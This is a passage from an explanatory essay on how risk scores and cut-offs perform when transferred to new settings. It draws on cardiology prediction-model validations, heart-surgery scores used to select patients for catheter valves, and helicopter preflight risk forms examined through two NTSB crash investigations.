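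The changes can also move the right cut-off in opposite directions. A rescue from a ridge has the extra 1.5 in its log-odds but, on these figures, ten times the benefit, so the right cut-off is 17. A company that had lowered its cut-off to 10 to keep the risk the same would turn down rescues worth making, while one that had kept its original cut-off would be nearly right, by luck. A more dangerous operation therefore does not always need a stricter cut-off, and "the same risk as before" is the right target only if the benefit and the loss are also unchanged.

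Wynants and colleagues argue that a cut-off is not part of the model. For example, a needless referral does more harm where patients wait a long time to see a specialist, because it delays someone who needs the appointment. The American cardiologists' associations lowered the threshold for preventing heart disease in their 2013 guidelines, and the US Preventive Services Task Force later raised it in its own.

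Accident records can reveal a missing hazard or a changed item. But if the company is now flying for a different reason, or a mishap would do a different amount of damage, the records won't show it, because mishaps will still occur at the predicted rate. The company has to notice these changes itself.

### What happened when heart models met new patients

The best large-scale evidence on how well models transfer to new settings comes from cardiology. In *External validations of cardiovascular clinical prediction models*, Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021) searched for every published external validation of 1,382 models. They found 2,030 validations, but 58% of the models had none. Median discrimination was 0.77 on the original patients and 0.73 on new ones.

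Wessler and colleagues measured the loss of discrimination as a share of the distance above 0.5, the level of chance. The typical loss was 11%. Clinicians on the team also judged how closely the new patients resembled the original ones, using factors such as where the researchers had recruited them, which treatment they received and when. The models lost more discrimination when the two groups were less alike.

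Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of cardiovascular disease clinical prediction models*, could go further because they had the records of individual patients from clinical trials. They ran 158 tests of 104 models themselves, and median discrimination fell from 0.76 to 0.64. The two studies compare as follows:

| New patients compared with the original ones | Loss of discrimination, Wessler and colleagues | Loss of discrimination, Gulati and colleagues | Calibration slope, Gulati and colleagues |
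|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 3.7% | (no such group) | (no such group) |
| Related | 9.0% | 30% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | 17.2% | 55% | 0.59 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute about half of the overall drop in the second study to the trial patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. The rest came from the models being wrong for these patients.

The calibration slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means that predicted risks are too spread out. The median across all the tests was 0.64. On the helicopter form, that slope would mean that each point added 0.19 to the log-odds instead of 0.3, so the predicted risk would be too high for high scores and too low for low ones. The slope was better when the patient groups were similar, but the average error in predicted risk was about half the actual rate of the outcome whether or not they were. Similarity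 between populations is therefore weak reassurance that a score still means the same risk.

One successful test doesn't offer much reassurance either. Wessler and colleagues reviewed 94 tests of a European heart-surgery score and found that its discrimination ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Calibration varies at least as much. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model for predicting deaths from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. In a new place, they could expect anywhere from about a quarter to nearly twice the predicted number of deaths.

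### How often a cut-off did harm

Gulati and colleagues also asked whether doctors would have done better to ignore the model. For a given cut-off, they compared acting on its predictions with the better of two crude policies, treating everybody or treating nobody. A model did net harm if the crude policy gave better results. Similarly, a flight form would do net harm if using it gave worse results than letting every flight go.

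In 132 tests, 8% of the models did harm when the cut-off equalled the patients' average risk, compared with 55% at half the average and 44% at twice the average. When the cut-off is near the average, the right decision for a typical patient is unclear, so even rough information helps. When it is further away, one of the crude policies is already right for most people, and a model's errors can easily outweigh what it adds.

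This is a problem for go/no-go forms, whose cut-offs are meant to stop only unusual operations. On the helicopter company's airport flights, the average risk is 0.17% and the cut-off is 2.4 times that. Purdue's cut-off is also far above its typical total.

Some 91% of the models did harm at one or more cut-offs between half and twice the average risk. Recalibration reduced this considerably:

| Correction | Models that did harm at some cut-off |
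|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Average risk corrected | 73% |
| Average risk and slope corrected | 53% |
| All weights re-estimated | 48% |

The helicopter company would correct the average risk by adding 1.5 to every ridge flight's score. Correcting the average risk alone made every model beneficial at a cut-off equal to that average, but many models were still harmful at cut-offs further from it.

Gulati and colleagues concede that the 91% may be too pessimistic, because a model counts as harmful even if it fails only at a cut-off that no doctor would use. The improvement may be overstated, since they appear to have corrected and retested each model on the same patients.

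### From new patients to new operations

None of these models was used as far from its original purpose as a charter form is when a crew uses it for ridge landings. Even the distantly related patients had, or were at risk of, the same broad condition, and the researchers checked for the same outcome. Wessler and colleagues excluded 156 tests in which the condition or the outcome didn't match. Gulati and colleagues could test only 104 of 674 candidate models, mostly because the trials had not recorded the items the other models needed. Both studies therefore left out the cases most like a new deployment type, such as a heart-failure score applied to stroke patients.

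A flight form may not lose more than 17% or 55% of its discrimination, even though the trend points that way. Some of the loss in medicine comes from overfitting, in which a model's weights partly reflect chance patterns in the original data. Experts who set points by judgement have no such data to overfit. Their form may have less accuracy to lose, and nobody has measured how accurate it was originally.

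## Heart-surgery scores used to select patients for catheter valves

Doctors used scores that predict death after open-heart surgery to choose patients for a different operation, in which they insert a new aortic valve through a catheter. Several hospitals then compared the scores with the deaths that followed.

The aortic valve is the heart's outlet to the body, and calcium narrows it in many older people. In the traditional operation, a surgeon opens the chest, connects the patient to a heart-lung machine, stops the heart and sews in a new valve. In the catheter procedure, called TAVI or TAVR, a doctor usually threads a folded valve up an artery from the groin and opens it inside the old one. If the leg arteries are unsuitable, the doctor can insert the valve through the chest wall and the tip of the heart.

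### Where the scores came from

*Clinical Utility and Limitations of Traditional Risk Scores* (Klausa, Świątoniowska-Lonc and colleagues, 2026) reviews the three scores that heart specialists used most. All three predict death in hospital or within about a month of surgery.

| Score | Year | Data | Items | Discrimination in surgical patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSCORE | 1999 | 19,030 patients at 128 European centres | 17 | 0.79 |
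| STS score | 2008 | Over 774,000 American operations, 2002 to 2006 | 30 to 40 | 0.81 |
| EuroSCORE II | 2012 | 22,381 patients, 2010 to 2011 | 18 | 0.81 |

STS stands for the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, an American body. About 60% of the original EuroSCORE patients had coronary bypass surgery and 30% had valve surgery. None had a catheter valve, because no doctor implanted one in a patient until 2002. The first version of EuroSCORE used whole-number points, which overstated risk for low-risk patients and understated it for high-risk ones. A later version, the logistic EuroSCORE, uses the full regression equation and gives a percentage, so a score of 20 means a predicted 20% chance of death.

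### A cut-off that sent patients elsewhere

Doctors treated a high score as a reason to choose a catheter valve over surgery, whereas a high total on a preflight form stops the flight. The usual cut-offs were about 20% on the logistic EuroSCORE and 8% on the STS score. Pighi, Giovannini and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Work-Up of the Aortic Patient*, give a fuller definition of high surgical risk that also includes patients who are frail or have a failing organ that surgery would not improve.

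A heart team of surgeons and cardiologists made the decision, and teams relied on the score to different degrees. At a German hospital in Aachen in 2008 and 2009, the team decided mainly on the logistic EuroSCORE. In American trials, doctors combined the STS score with the team's overall judgement. A team could choose the catheter for a patient with a low score if, for example, the patient had a porcelain aorta, which is so hardened by calcium that clamping it is dangerous. The scores have no item for this condition.

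A surgical score might predict how dangerous surgery would be for a patient, which is the risk its designers modelled. It might also predict the patient's risk of dying after the catheter procedure, although nobody in the original data had undergone it. Choosing between the operations requires both risks, and a single number cannot supply them. The evidence for each prediction is different.

### The risk of the surgery that patients avoided

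In *The European System for Cardiac Operative Risk Evaluation (EuroSCORE) is not appropriate*, Kalavrouziotis, Li and colleagues (2009) tested only how well the score predicted surgical deaths. They looked back at all 1,421 patients who had open aortic valve replacement at a hospital in Halifax, Canada, between 1995 and 2005. Early catheter studies had treated a logistic EuroSCORE above 20% as too high for surgery, but this hospital had operated on 237 patients with scores above that cut-off.

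| Logistic EuroSCORE | Patients | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | 237 | 38.7% | 11.4% |
| 20% or below | 1,184 | 7.1% | 3.2% |

The score implied about 92 deaths in the high-risk group, but 27 patients died. More than half of the group were still alive after five years. Kalavrouziotis and colleagues do not give a discrimination statistic, but patients with higher scores died more often. They note that early catheter studies reported death rates of 7% to 22% within 30 days. A patient whom a heart team turned away from surgery because of the score may therefore have been no safer in the short term with a catheter valve, although the study did not compare the two treatments.

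The Halifax patients differed from typical catheter patients. Only a third of the high-risk group were 80 or older, and a quarter were in a critical state before the operation. Surgeons had also agreed to operate on all of them. Kalavrouziotis and colleagues reply that their hospital refused few of the patients discussed at its case conference, and that in another study refused patients had similar EuroSCOREs to accepted ones. The second point arguably counts against them, because if the scores were similar, surgeons were refusing people for reasons the score left out, and more than 11% of those people might have died if operated on.

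Goetzenich, Deppe and colleagues (2012), in *EuroScore 2 for identification of patients for transapical aortic valve replacement*, found a similar overestimate in Aachen. Among 130 patients who had open surgery, the logistic EuroSCORE predicted 10.6% deaths, but only three patients (2.3%) died. The STS score predicted 3.2%, though its discrimination was lower, at 0.77 compared with 0.87 for the logistic EuroSCORE. The result is weak evidence about high-risk surgery because there were so few deaths and the team had given many high-scoring patients catheter valves instead.

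A cut-off can still be useful when the score overestimates risk. At the Halifax ratios of actual to predicted deaths, a logistic EuroSCORE of 20% meant a real risk of 6% to 9%, close to the STS cut-off of 8%. A team that used 20% only as a dividing line might therefore have chosen reasonable patients, but it would have misled a patient by telling them they had a 1 in 5 chance of dying in surgery.

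The two scores could still select very different people. Of the 206 patients in Aachen, 65 had a logistic EuroSCORE above 20%, but only 10 exceeded the STS cut-off, which Goetzenich and colleagues put at 10%. Of the nine patients who died after either operation, eight were above the EuroSCORE cut-off and two were above the STS cut-off.

### Deaths after the catheter procedure

The other 76 patients in Aachen received a catheter valve through the chest wall, so the same study also tests how well surgical scores predict deaths after catheter valve placement. Silva, Caramori and colleagues (2015), in *Performance of Surgical Risk Scores to Predict Mortality after Transcatheter Aortic Valve*, tested five scores on 418 catheter patients at 18 Brazilian centres, nearly all of whom received the valve through a leg artery. The Ambler and Guaragna scores are two more scores for predicting death after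 valve surgery. All deaths in the table occurred within 30 days.

| Study | Score | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzenich and colleagues | Logistic EuroSCORE | 27.4% | 7.9% | 0.73 |
| | EuroSCORE II | 6.2% | 7.9% | not given |
| | STS | 6.3% | 7.9% | 0.56 |
| Silva and colleagues | Logistic EuroSCORE | 20.2% | 9.1% | 0.58 |
| | EuroSCORE II | 6.5% | 9.1% | 0.54 |
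| | STS | 14.7% | 9.1% | 0.48 |
| | Ambler | 7.0% | 9.1% | 0.57 |
| | Guaragna | 17.3% | 9.1% | 0.52 |

In the Brazilian study, no score ranked patients clearly better than chance, but with only 38 deaths, the study could have missed a modest ability to rank them. The six catheter deaths in Aachen provide even less evidence. All five scores in the Brazilian study passed a standard test of calibration, including one that predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the test being weak in small samples.

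Goetzenich and colleagues also tested ACEF, a score based on age, kidney function and how strongly the heart pumps. It ranked the catheter patients by risk better than the other scores did, with a discrimination of 0.83. A heart team choosing by discrimination alone would therefore have picked ACEF, although it underestimated mortality the most, predicting that 1.6% of patients would die when 7.9% did.

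Larger studies found somewhat better discrimination. *Risk modeling in transcatheter aortic valve replacement remains unsolved* covers 2,946 German patients who received catheter valves between 2008 and 2018. Discrimination ranged from 0.60 to 0.67 across six scores, and the STS score did best. The logistic EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 23.4%, about six times the actual 3.7%.

For *Surgical Mortality Risk Scores in Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* (2023), Iacovelli, Loizzi and colleagues followed 1,763 catheter patients at five Italian centres. They tested whether surgical scores predicted any of several serious problems within 30 days, including death, stroke, life-threatening bleeding and kidney injury. About 14% of patients had at least one. Discrimination was between 0.57 and 0.60 for the three main scores, and close to 0.5 when the researchers used a newer definition that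 counts more complications.

The study does not report deaths within 30 days, but 3.6% of its patients died within a year. The average predictions for the first month alone were higher, at 16.2% for the logistic EuroSCORE, 5.9% for EuroSCORE II and 4.7% for the STS score. The true gap may be smaller, because 3.6% is suspiciously low. *Early predictive value of prediction models for mortality after transcatheter aortic valve* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies and found that 13.7% of catheter patients died within a year.

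Klausa and colleagues put the discrimination of surgical scores in catheter patients at 0.62 to 0.70, but consider poor calibration the bigger problem. They conclude that EuroSCORE II overstates risk for low- and intermediate-risk patients and understates it for frail and high-risk ones. The first claim is better supported than the second. In the German study, all six scores overestimated deaths, especially among high-risk patients. Klausa and colleagues may partly be referring to harms other than death, since they mention kidney and neurological complications, which these scores were never meant to predict. Their review is also a narrative one, with no formal check on the quality of the studies.

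### Why the scores fitted badly

Much of the logistic EuroSCORE's overestimate comes from its use of data on operations from 1995, since heart surgery has become safer. EuroSCORE II uses newer data, which largely corrected the average prediction. It predicted that 2.8% of the surgical patients in Aachen would die, and 2.3% did.

The surgical data also included few people like those who later received catheter valves. Klausa and colleagues point out that in the 1990s, doctors considered many very old and frail patients inoperable. Such patients never entered a surgical database, so a regression could only extrapolate to them from healthier people. In Halifax, the gap between predicted and actual deaths widened as the score rose.

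Several important items were missing from the surgical scores, and some matter more for one operation than the other. A porcelain aorta makes surgery dangerous but is much less of an obstacle to a catheter. The scores record whether a patient has diseased arteries outside the heart, but not whether the leg arteries are wide and clear enough for a catheter. If they are not, the catheter team may have to use a riskier route. Frailty matters for both operations, but it is hard to add to a score because doctors disagree about how to measure it. Pighi and colleagues describe a study in which between 26% and 68% of the same group of catheter patients were frail, depending on which of seven scales was used.

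Other items on the surgical scores probably mattered less for the catheter procedure. Silva and colleagues suggest that a condition that makes it hard to survive having the chest opened and being put on a heart-lung machine may have little effect when neither is done. They cite a study of patients whom surgeons had judged inoperable. Those with a technical obstacle to surgery, such as a porcelain aorta or a deformed chest wall, did better after receiving a catheter valve than those who were too ill for surgery.

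Catheter patients were also mostly old and ill, which makes them hard for any score to rank, as Gulati and colleagues found with patients in clinical trials. But this cannot be the whole explanation. The PARTNER trial randomly assigned high-risk patients to surgery or a catheter valve, so the two groups were equally alike. According to Silva and colleagues, the STS score predicted death after surgery in that trial but not after the catheter procedure. (They also cite a German study of 426 catheter patients in which it did predict death.)

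### A score built from catheter patients

Once enough people had catheter valves, researchers could build a score from their records. Edwards, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Development and validation of a risk prediction model for in-hospital mortality*, used 13,718 patients from a national registry run by the STS and the American College of Cardiology (ACC) to build the STS/ACC score, which predicts death in hospital after the catheter procedure. Being on dialysis multiplies the odds of death by 3.25, and severe lung disease multiplies them by 1.67. Using a route other than the leg artery, which no surgical score had an item for, multiplies them by 1.96.

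In a further 6,868 patients, the score was well calibrated, but its discrimination was only 0.66. Other researchers found it did little better than the STS score. *TAVI risk scoring using established versus new scoring systems* (Arsalan, Weferling and colleagues, 2017) compared the two in 946 German patients, and *Assessment of TVT and STS Risk Score Performances* (Al-Azizi, Shih and colleagues, 2023) compared them in 3,270 patients in Texas. Wang and colleagues pooled results from several countries.

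| Test | Discrimination of the STS score | Discrimination of the STS/ACC score |
|---|---|---|
| Arsalan and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Al-Azizi and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The new score has practical advantages. Arsalan and colleagues count 12 items, compared with 28 for the STS score, so it is quicker to fill in and leaves less room for disagreement. Its predictions were also closer to the actual death rate in Texas, at least for the patients it was designed for:

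| Surgical risk group | Deaths within 30 days | Predicted by STS | Predicted by STS/ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoperable | 6.0% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| High | 3.6% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Intermediate | 0.9% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Low | 0.5% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

Edwards and colleagues collected their data when American doctors could offer catheter valves commercially only to inoperable and high-risk patients. When healthier people began to receive them, the purpose-built score overstated their risk about threefold or more, as surgical scores had done, although the low-risk figure rests on a single death. In the high-risk group, the score's prediction matched deaths within 30 days partly by luck. The score predicts deaths in hospital, and only 1.9% of that group died there, compared with the predicted 3.9%. The other deaths within 30 days happened to make up the difference.

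Other purpose-built scores also discriminated less well on new patients. A German score drew on patients who had either operation, but only about 5% of them had a catheter valve. Its discrimination was 0.81 on its own data and 0.62 on Arsalan's patients. A French score's discrimination fell from 0.67 to 0.59 when its designers tested it on patients they had held back.

Machine-learning models look better in Wang and colleagues' review, with a pooled discrimination of at least 0.70. However, many researchers tested their models on patients from the same source they had used to build them, and Wang and colleagues rate the statistical analysis in many studies as prone to bias. Better data on frailty may help, and a later model from the American registry includes measures of how well patients function. Al-Azizi and colleagues say that some fatal complications are unpredictable, which would limit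 any score.

The developers of the STS/ACC score never meant it to determine the choice of operation. MDedge reports that they call it "one element in the selection process", alongside a physical examination and clinical judgement.

### How trials changed the cut-off

The original cut-off was based on the idea that catheter valves were for people who could not safely have surgery. Researchers then used surgical scores to recruit healthier patients for trials. Iacovelli and colleagues list examples such as PARTNER 2, in intermediate-risk patients, and PARTNER 3 and Evolut Low Risk, in low-risk patients. In these trials, catheter valves were not meaningfully worse than surgery. A high score was no longer needed to justify a catheter valve, and scores were then used mainly to show which trial's patients a person resembled.

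According to Pighi and colleagues, the 2021 European guidelines recommended the catheter for patients over 75 or at high surgical risk, and surgery for younger patients whose STS score or EuroSCORE II was below 4%. The 2025 guidelines lowered the age to 70. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2025) says this applies whatever the estimated surgical risk, provided that the anatomy is suitable and the valve has the normal three leaflets. *ESC Congress Update on ESC/EACTS 2025 Valvular Heart Disease Guidelines* (2025) adds the condition that the doctor can reach the heart through a leg artery. The old scores counted diseased arteries only as a risk factor for surgery, but under the new guidelines the choice of treatment depends partly on whether a catheter can pass through them.

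Fabien Praz, who co-chaired the guidelines task force, told Cardiovascular News (*ESC 2025*, 2025) that the new age threshold better reflects the patients in the randomised trials. Surgical risk still matters below that age. PCRonline's *Key updates in valvular heart disease management* gives surgery as the standard for patients under 70 at low surgical risk. The main concern for these patients is how long the valve will last and whether they will need another, which a prediction of death within 30 days does not address.

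US guidelines recommend surgery for most patients under 65, but nearly a third of patients aged 40 to 65 who need a new valve now get a catheter valve, as Hindustan Times' *A Breakthrough Heart Procedure Comes With Risky Tradeoffs* reports. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, updated its coverage rules in September 2026. Every case review must include at least one cardiac surgeon and one cardiologist who performs such procedures, according to the imaging company Circle Cardiovascular Imaging (2026).

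Patients judged low risk died more often in ordinary hospitals than in the trials. The American College of Cardiology's *Real-World TAVR Outcomes in Low-Risk Patients From the STS/ACC TVT Registry* (2025) describes a study by Andrew Vekstein and colleagues of 108,407 patients whom their care teams judged low risk. Only 42,093 would have been eligible for the low-risk trials. HCN, under the same title, reports that 3.1% of patients in the registry died within a year, compared with 1% in the trials, although the STS scores were identical. Trials exclude patients for many reasons that a surgical score does not record, so a hospital cannot assume that its patients with low scores will have a death rate as low as the trials'.

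Age can also be a misleading guide to risk. *Increased One-Year Mortality in Younger Patients Undergoing TAVR* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) summarises a study by Sondos Alabbadi and colleagues of 583,215 American patients who received catheter valves. Younger patients were more likely to be classed as low risk, but after adjustment for other differences they were more likely to die within a year. One plausible reason is that doctors usually recommend surgery for younger patients, so those who get a catheter valve often have another serious illness.

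### The case for an ill-fitting score

A catheter-valve trial with many hospitals needs an entry rule that all of them can apply before treatment. Without one, a hospital might label a patient "high-risk" whom another would consider routine, and readers couldn't tell which patients the results applied to. EuroSCORE and the STS score were already familiar and gave hospitals a common measure. Klausa and colleagues, among the scores' sharper critics, still call them a cornerstone of these trials.

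Randomisation also keeps the comparison between treatments fair when the score is inaccurate. If a score overstates everyone's surgical risk threefold, the label "high risk" is wrong, but the error is the same for patients who go on to have surgery and those who get the catheter valve. This is a good defence of using the scores to recruit patients, provided that all the hospitals use the same score and cut-off.

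The Aachen team took its 20% cut-off from recommendations that accompanied early trials of a catheter valve called CoreValve, then used it as the main basis for deciding which operation a patient would have. Using a cut-off in a trial does not justify using it to choose treatment outside one. The team did not assign patients randomly, so it could not show whether those given catheter valves would have done better with surgery.

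## Hazards and flights that a preflight form leaves out

The surgical scores had no item for a porcelain aorta, so a patient with one could score the same as a patient without. Preflight forms can have the same gap. A hazard with no item adds zero to the total, so someone who reads the total later can't tell whether the pilot looked for the hazard and found it absent or the form left it out.

A form written for aeroplanes misses much of what makes a helicopter landing risky. An airport has a runway of known length and often a weather report, but a helicopter pilot who lands beside a road has neither and must judge the size of the clearing, its surface, and whether there are wires across it. Patrick Veillette, in *A Flight Risk Assessment Tool For BizAv, Part 3*, gives landing zones away from airports as a clear reason to modify a form for helicopters. The FAA's 2007 form has no items for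 confined or dusty landing sites.

A borrowed form also has items that can never apply to the new flights. A wet runway added 3 of the 20 points on the Dallas flight, but a helicopter landing in a field cannot get those points. With fewer points available, the old cut-off is more lenient, even before accounting for the missing hazards.

Air-ambulance flights differ from charter flights even when the helicopter is the same. A charter company usually has time to plan. An air-ambulance pilot may get a call at 2 a.m. and fly to a place where they have never landed, as someone in the business explains in the FAA's *Fast-Paced Flights, High-Stake Decisions*. Hospitals also call one company after another until one accepts, which is known as helicopter shopping. The last company may not know that others have refused because of the weather, and a form written for charters may well have no item for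 earlier refusals.

Another company's refusal to fly can be strong evidence that a flight is dangerous. Suppose the company refuses 40% of the flights that would end in a mishap and 5% of the flights that would not (both figures are invented). A refusal then multiplies the odds of a mishap by eight. On the invented helicopter form from earlier, where each point adds 0.3 to the log-odds, that is about 7 points. It would add fewer points if the company refused because of bad weather that the pilot had already scored under another item.

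### The American air-ambulance rule

American regulations require each helicopter air-ambulance company to have a procedure for finding out whether another air-ambulance company has turned a flight down (eCFR, *Helicopter Air Ambulance Equipment, Operations, and Training Requirements*, 2014). Each company also needs an FAA-approved worksheet that covers the route and landing site, the crew's fatigue and stress, and the weather at departure, on the way and at the destination. It must also set a level of risk above which a manager has to approve the flight.

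The pilot must complete and sign the worksheet before the first leg. At companies with ten or more air-ambulance helicopters, a specialist on the ground must check every entry and confirm in writing that the flight can be conducted safely.

The FAA's *Advisory Circular 135-14B* (2015) explains how to comply. A company gives each factor a value for its likelihood and severity, then combines the values into a total. Another company's refusal of the flight counts if the reason was bad weather, but not if its helicopter was broken. The circular reproduces one operator's form and warns that both the numbers and the choice of factors reflect that operator's needs. An inland company, for example, can leave out flights over water, which a company on an island has to include. If a company adds a new type of operation, such as flying with night-vision goggles, the FAA expects it to look for new hazards.

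According to the circular, best practice is to leave the patient's condition out of the risk analysis and not to tell the pilot about it beforehand. A pilot who knows that a child is dying may be tempted to understate the hazards. The omission seems to conflict with the B/L rule, under which a dying patient justifies more risk than a stable one, but the company can still take the benefit of a typical medical flight into account when it sets the cut-off.

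### Survival Flight, 2019

Early on 29 January 2019, a hospital in Pomeroy, Ohio, wanted a helicopter to take a patient to Columbus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reported in *Helicopter Air Ambulance Collision with Terrain* (2020) that a hospital technician contacted two other companies before Survival Flight, and that both declined because of the weather. When Survival Flight accepted, however, only the first company had refused and the second was still checking the weather, according to the NTSB's earlier factual report, *Operational Factors/ Human Performance* (2019).

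Survival Flight's night pilot accepted the request 28 seconds after the company's control centre asked him for a weather check. His shift was ending, so a colleague still on her way to work took the flight. She boarded a helicopter with its engine already running and took off at 6:28. A minute later, the control centre asked for her release information by radio, and she replied that she was green in all categories. She flew through two bands of snow, probably lost sight of the ground in the second, and descended while turning back. The helicopter hit trees at about 6:50, killing her, a nurse and a paramedic.

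The company's worksheet used colours to rate four areas: the environment, the aircraft, the people on board and the type of flight. Green meant normal conditions. Amber required the pilot and the control centre to discuss ways to lower the risk, amber critical required a manager's approval, and red stopped the flight. One bad area was enough to raise the level, so a well-maintained aircraft could not offset bad weather. The regulation also required criteria for weather along the route and a procedure for finding out about earlier refusals, but the worksheet had neither.

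Investigators entered the flight's details into a sample worksheet that included all the components in the FAA's circular. The flight was rated amber critical, two levels above the green rating it had departed with. They also tried two other operators' worksheets, and either one would have stopped the flight because of the weather. Aviation Week's *Crash Unveils Safety Culture Clash, Part 3* reports that the circular's method would have cancelled the flight too, but according to the NTSB, a manager could still have approved it.

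Survival Flight's worksheet lacked two items, en route weather and earlier refusals, and including them changed the result. The NTSB gives a result only for the complete worksheet, so it is unclear how much each item contributed. Weather was probably more important, since it stopped the flight on the other operators' worksheets and was also the reason for the refusals.

A complete worksheet might still have given this crew a low score. The night pilot remembered seeing no precipitation on the route and no icing warning, although a warning of moderate icing below 8,000 feet was in force. After a 28-second check, he might have entered nothing under en route weather, whereas the investigators knew about the snow when they scored the flight.

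The weather display that air-ambulance pilots use also left out data from a radar in Columbus that had detected precipitation along the route. Even so, a pilot at one of the other companies saw snow showers on the same display and refused the flight.

A form item about earlier refusals depends on somebody asking about them. The technician said she had told Survival Flight about the refusal, but in the recorded calls she did not mention it and the control centre's specialist did not ask. The specialist was watching a website where companies post flights they have turned down because of the weather, but nobody had posted this one. Some current and former employees told the NTSB that the control centre also used the website to find business.

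Survival Flight's staff often did not complete the worksheet at all. The NTSB's *Operational Factors presentation* lists this separately from the missing items. The company's manual asked for an estimate at the start of each shift but did not require a worksheet before each flight, although the regulation required one. Neither pilot completed one for the fatal flight, and the night pilot expected his colleague to do it when she got back.

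The night pilot had rated the shift amber at the start because of the weather. He left the rating unchanged so that the control centre would have to call him before accepting a flight, which would give him more time to check conditions. On the control centre's log for this flight, somebody had crossed out the amber rating for the environment and written green.

The FAA inspector who approved the deficient worksheet was not qualified to fly helicopters and did not know that the two items were missing. In the three years before the accident, the agency carried out 51 checks on Survival Flight without an unfavourable finding. After the accident, the company added a line about en route weather to its form but did not add one about refusals.

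A similar combination occurred in 2023, when an air-ambulance aeroplane crashed in Nevada and killed five people. FLYING's *NTSB Final Report Points to Breakup in Fatal Air Ambulance Crash* reports that the operator had not completed the required risk assessment or told the crew about earlier cancellations due to weather.

### Orbic Air, 2024

A pilot at Orbic Air, a charter company in Burbank, California, filled in a preflight risk form before flying four passengers and a second pilot from Palm Springs towards Boulder City, Nevada, on 9 February 2024. The helicopter flew into rain and snow over the desert at night and crashed, killing all six people on board. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, published in May 2025, gives his score as 12. Orbic treated scores up to 15 as low risk. Higher scores required a review by managers, and a score above 20 could mean cancelling the flight.

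The pilot had completed the form about four and a half hours before take-off:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:13 | The pilot completes the form |
| About 16:15 | The maintenance director starts a test flight after repairs to the helicopter |
| 17:27 | The pilot leaves for Burbank and finds on the way that the radar altimeter is not working |
| 18:22 | The helicopter leaves Burbank to collect the passengers in Palm Springs |
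| 19:04 | Forecasters update the outlook, with lower cloud and showers of rain and snow |
| 20:45 | The charter flight takes off, after a delay over a lost passport |
| 22:08 | The helicopter crashes |

The NTSB questioned the entries for maintenance, weather, duty hours and the second pilot. It concluded that the flight should have scored at least 18, even with some leniency on duty hours and the second pilot. The second pilot's role helps to explain the leniency, since he could help with navigation and the radio but company policy did not let him touch the controls on a charter flight.

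The NTSB does not say how many of the six missing points came from mistakes made at 16:13 and how many from later changes. The pilot could not have known then that the radar altimeter would fail on the way to Burbank, although it had already given trouble. The 14:02 forecast mentioned rain and snow showers, but the update forecasting lower cloud was not issued until 19:04. The passport delay also lengthened his day. A score can therefore be right when the pilot completes the form and too low by take-off. The form was online, and both pilots spent about 50 minutes on their phones in the Palm Springs lobby, but the NTSB found no evidence that the pilot updated it.

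A correct score might not have prevented the flight. At 18 points, the software would have emailed the managers, who would have had to discuss how to lower the risk. But Orbic's president was already following the flight. He had talked to the pilots about the weather and had no concerns. He also knew about the altimeter and had told the pilot not to take the flight if it wasn't working, but neither of them brought it up again. FAA rules required a working radar altimeter for the charter, so its failure should have ruled out the flight whatever the score.

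Orbic required the form only for charter flights, which come under Part 135 of the FAA's regulations. The two flights that brought the helicopter to Palm Springs came under Part 91, the general rules for private flying, so nobody had to score them. Although the fatal flight was scored, the pilot had found the broken altimeter on an exempt flight. A new form might have made him enter the fault, but the move to Palm Springs did not require one.

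The empty flight home would have crossed the same desert at night. Orbic's safety manager called it high-risk and said the pilot would have completed a new form, while the director of operations said Part 91 flights did not need one. Managers could ask for a form if they thought an exempt flight was dangerous, but they had to judge the risk before they had a score.

The air-ambulance rule closes part of this gap. A flight to collect a patient counts as an air-ambulance operation if medical staff are on board, so Survival Flight's helicopter needed a worksheet even though it had no patient yet. The regulation requires a worksheet only before the first leg. Under the FAA's circular, the pilot may not need a full new analysis when the route or destination changes if the original covered that possibility, but should still update it for changes in fuel, fatigue, weather or the aircraft's condition.

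### Incomplete forms and neglected forms

The two accidents involve four different problems:

| Problem | Survival Flight | Orbic Air |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard missing from the form | No items for en route weather or earlier refusals | The NTSB identifies none |
| Flight not scored | No worksheet before take-off | Positioning flights exempt, but the fatal flight scored |
| Wrong entry | Green for the environment | Doubtful entries for weather, maintenance, duty hours and second pilot |
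| No update | No new worksheet after the shift estimate | Form about four and a half hours old at take-off |

Each problem needs its own remedy. Adding an item for en route weather does not help if nobody completes the worksheet. Requiring a form for every leg would have given Orbic's pilot more chances to report the altimeter, but he could still have entered the wrong weather. A company could deal with old forms by making each one expire after an hour or two, or whenever the forecast changes.

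Neither accident clearly involved a form used for flights it wasn't designed for. Survival Flight's worksheet was designed for air-ambulance flights, and the accident flight was one. The worksheet lacked items it should have had, and leaving it unfilled was neglect. Orbic's pilot used a charter company's form for a charter flight, but he made doubtful entries and didn't update them, which was also neglect.

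Orbic's exemption for positioning flights comes closest to a mismatch between form and operation. The company used a legal category to decide which flights to score, but darkness and snow are just as dangerous to a pilot flying without passengers. The case against using an aeroplane form for helicopters, or a charter form for ambulance calls, therefore depends on the hazards themselves and on advice from the FAA and Veillette, and these two crashes add little to it.

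### The flights that nobody counts

Investigators study these flights because they crashed. The NTSB's *Safety and Industry Data Improvements for Part 135 Operations* reviews 116 fatal and 460 nonfatal accidents between 2010 and 2022. A set of accidents cannot include the flights that a form rightly stopped or the risky flights that landed safely.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose 10,000 flights include 10 that end in a mishap, and two forms each flag some flights as high-risk:

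| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Mishap flights flagged | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Safe flights flagged | 999 of 9,990 | 7,992 of 9,990 |
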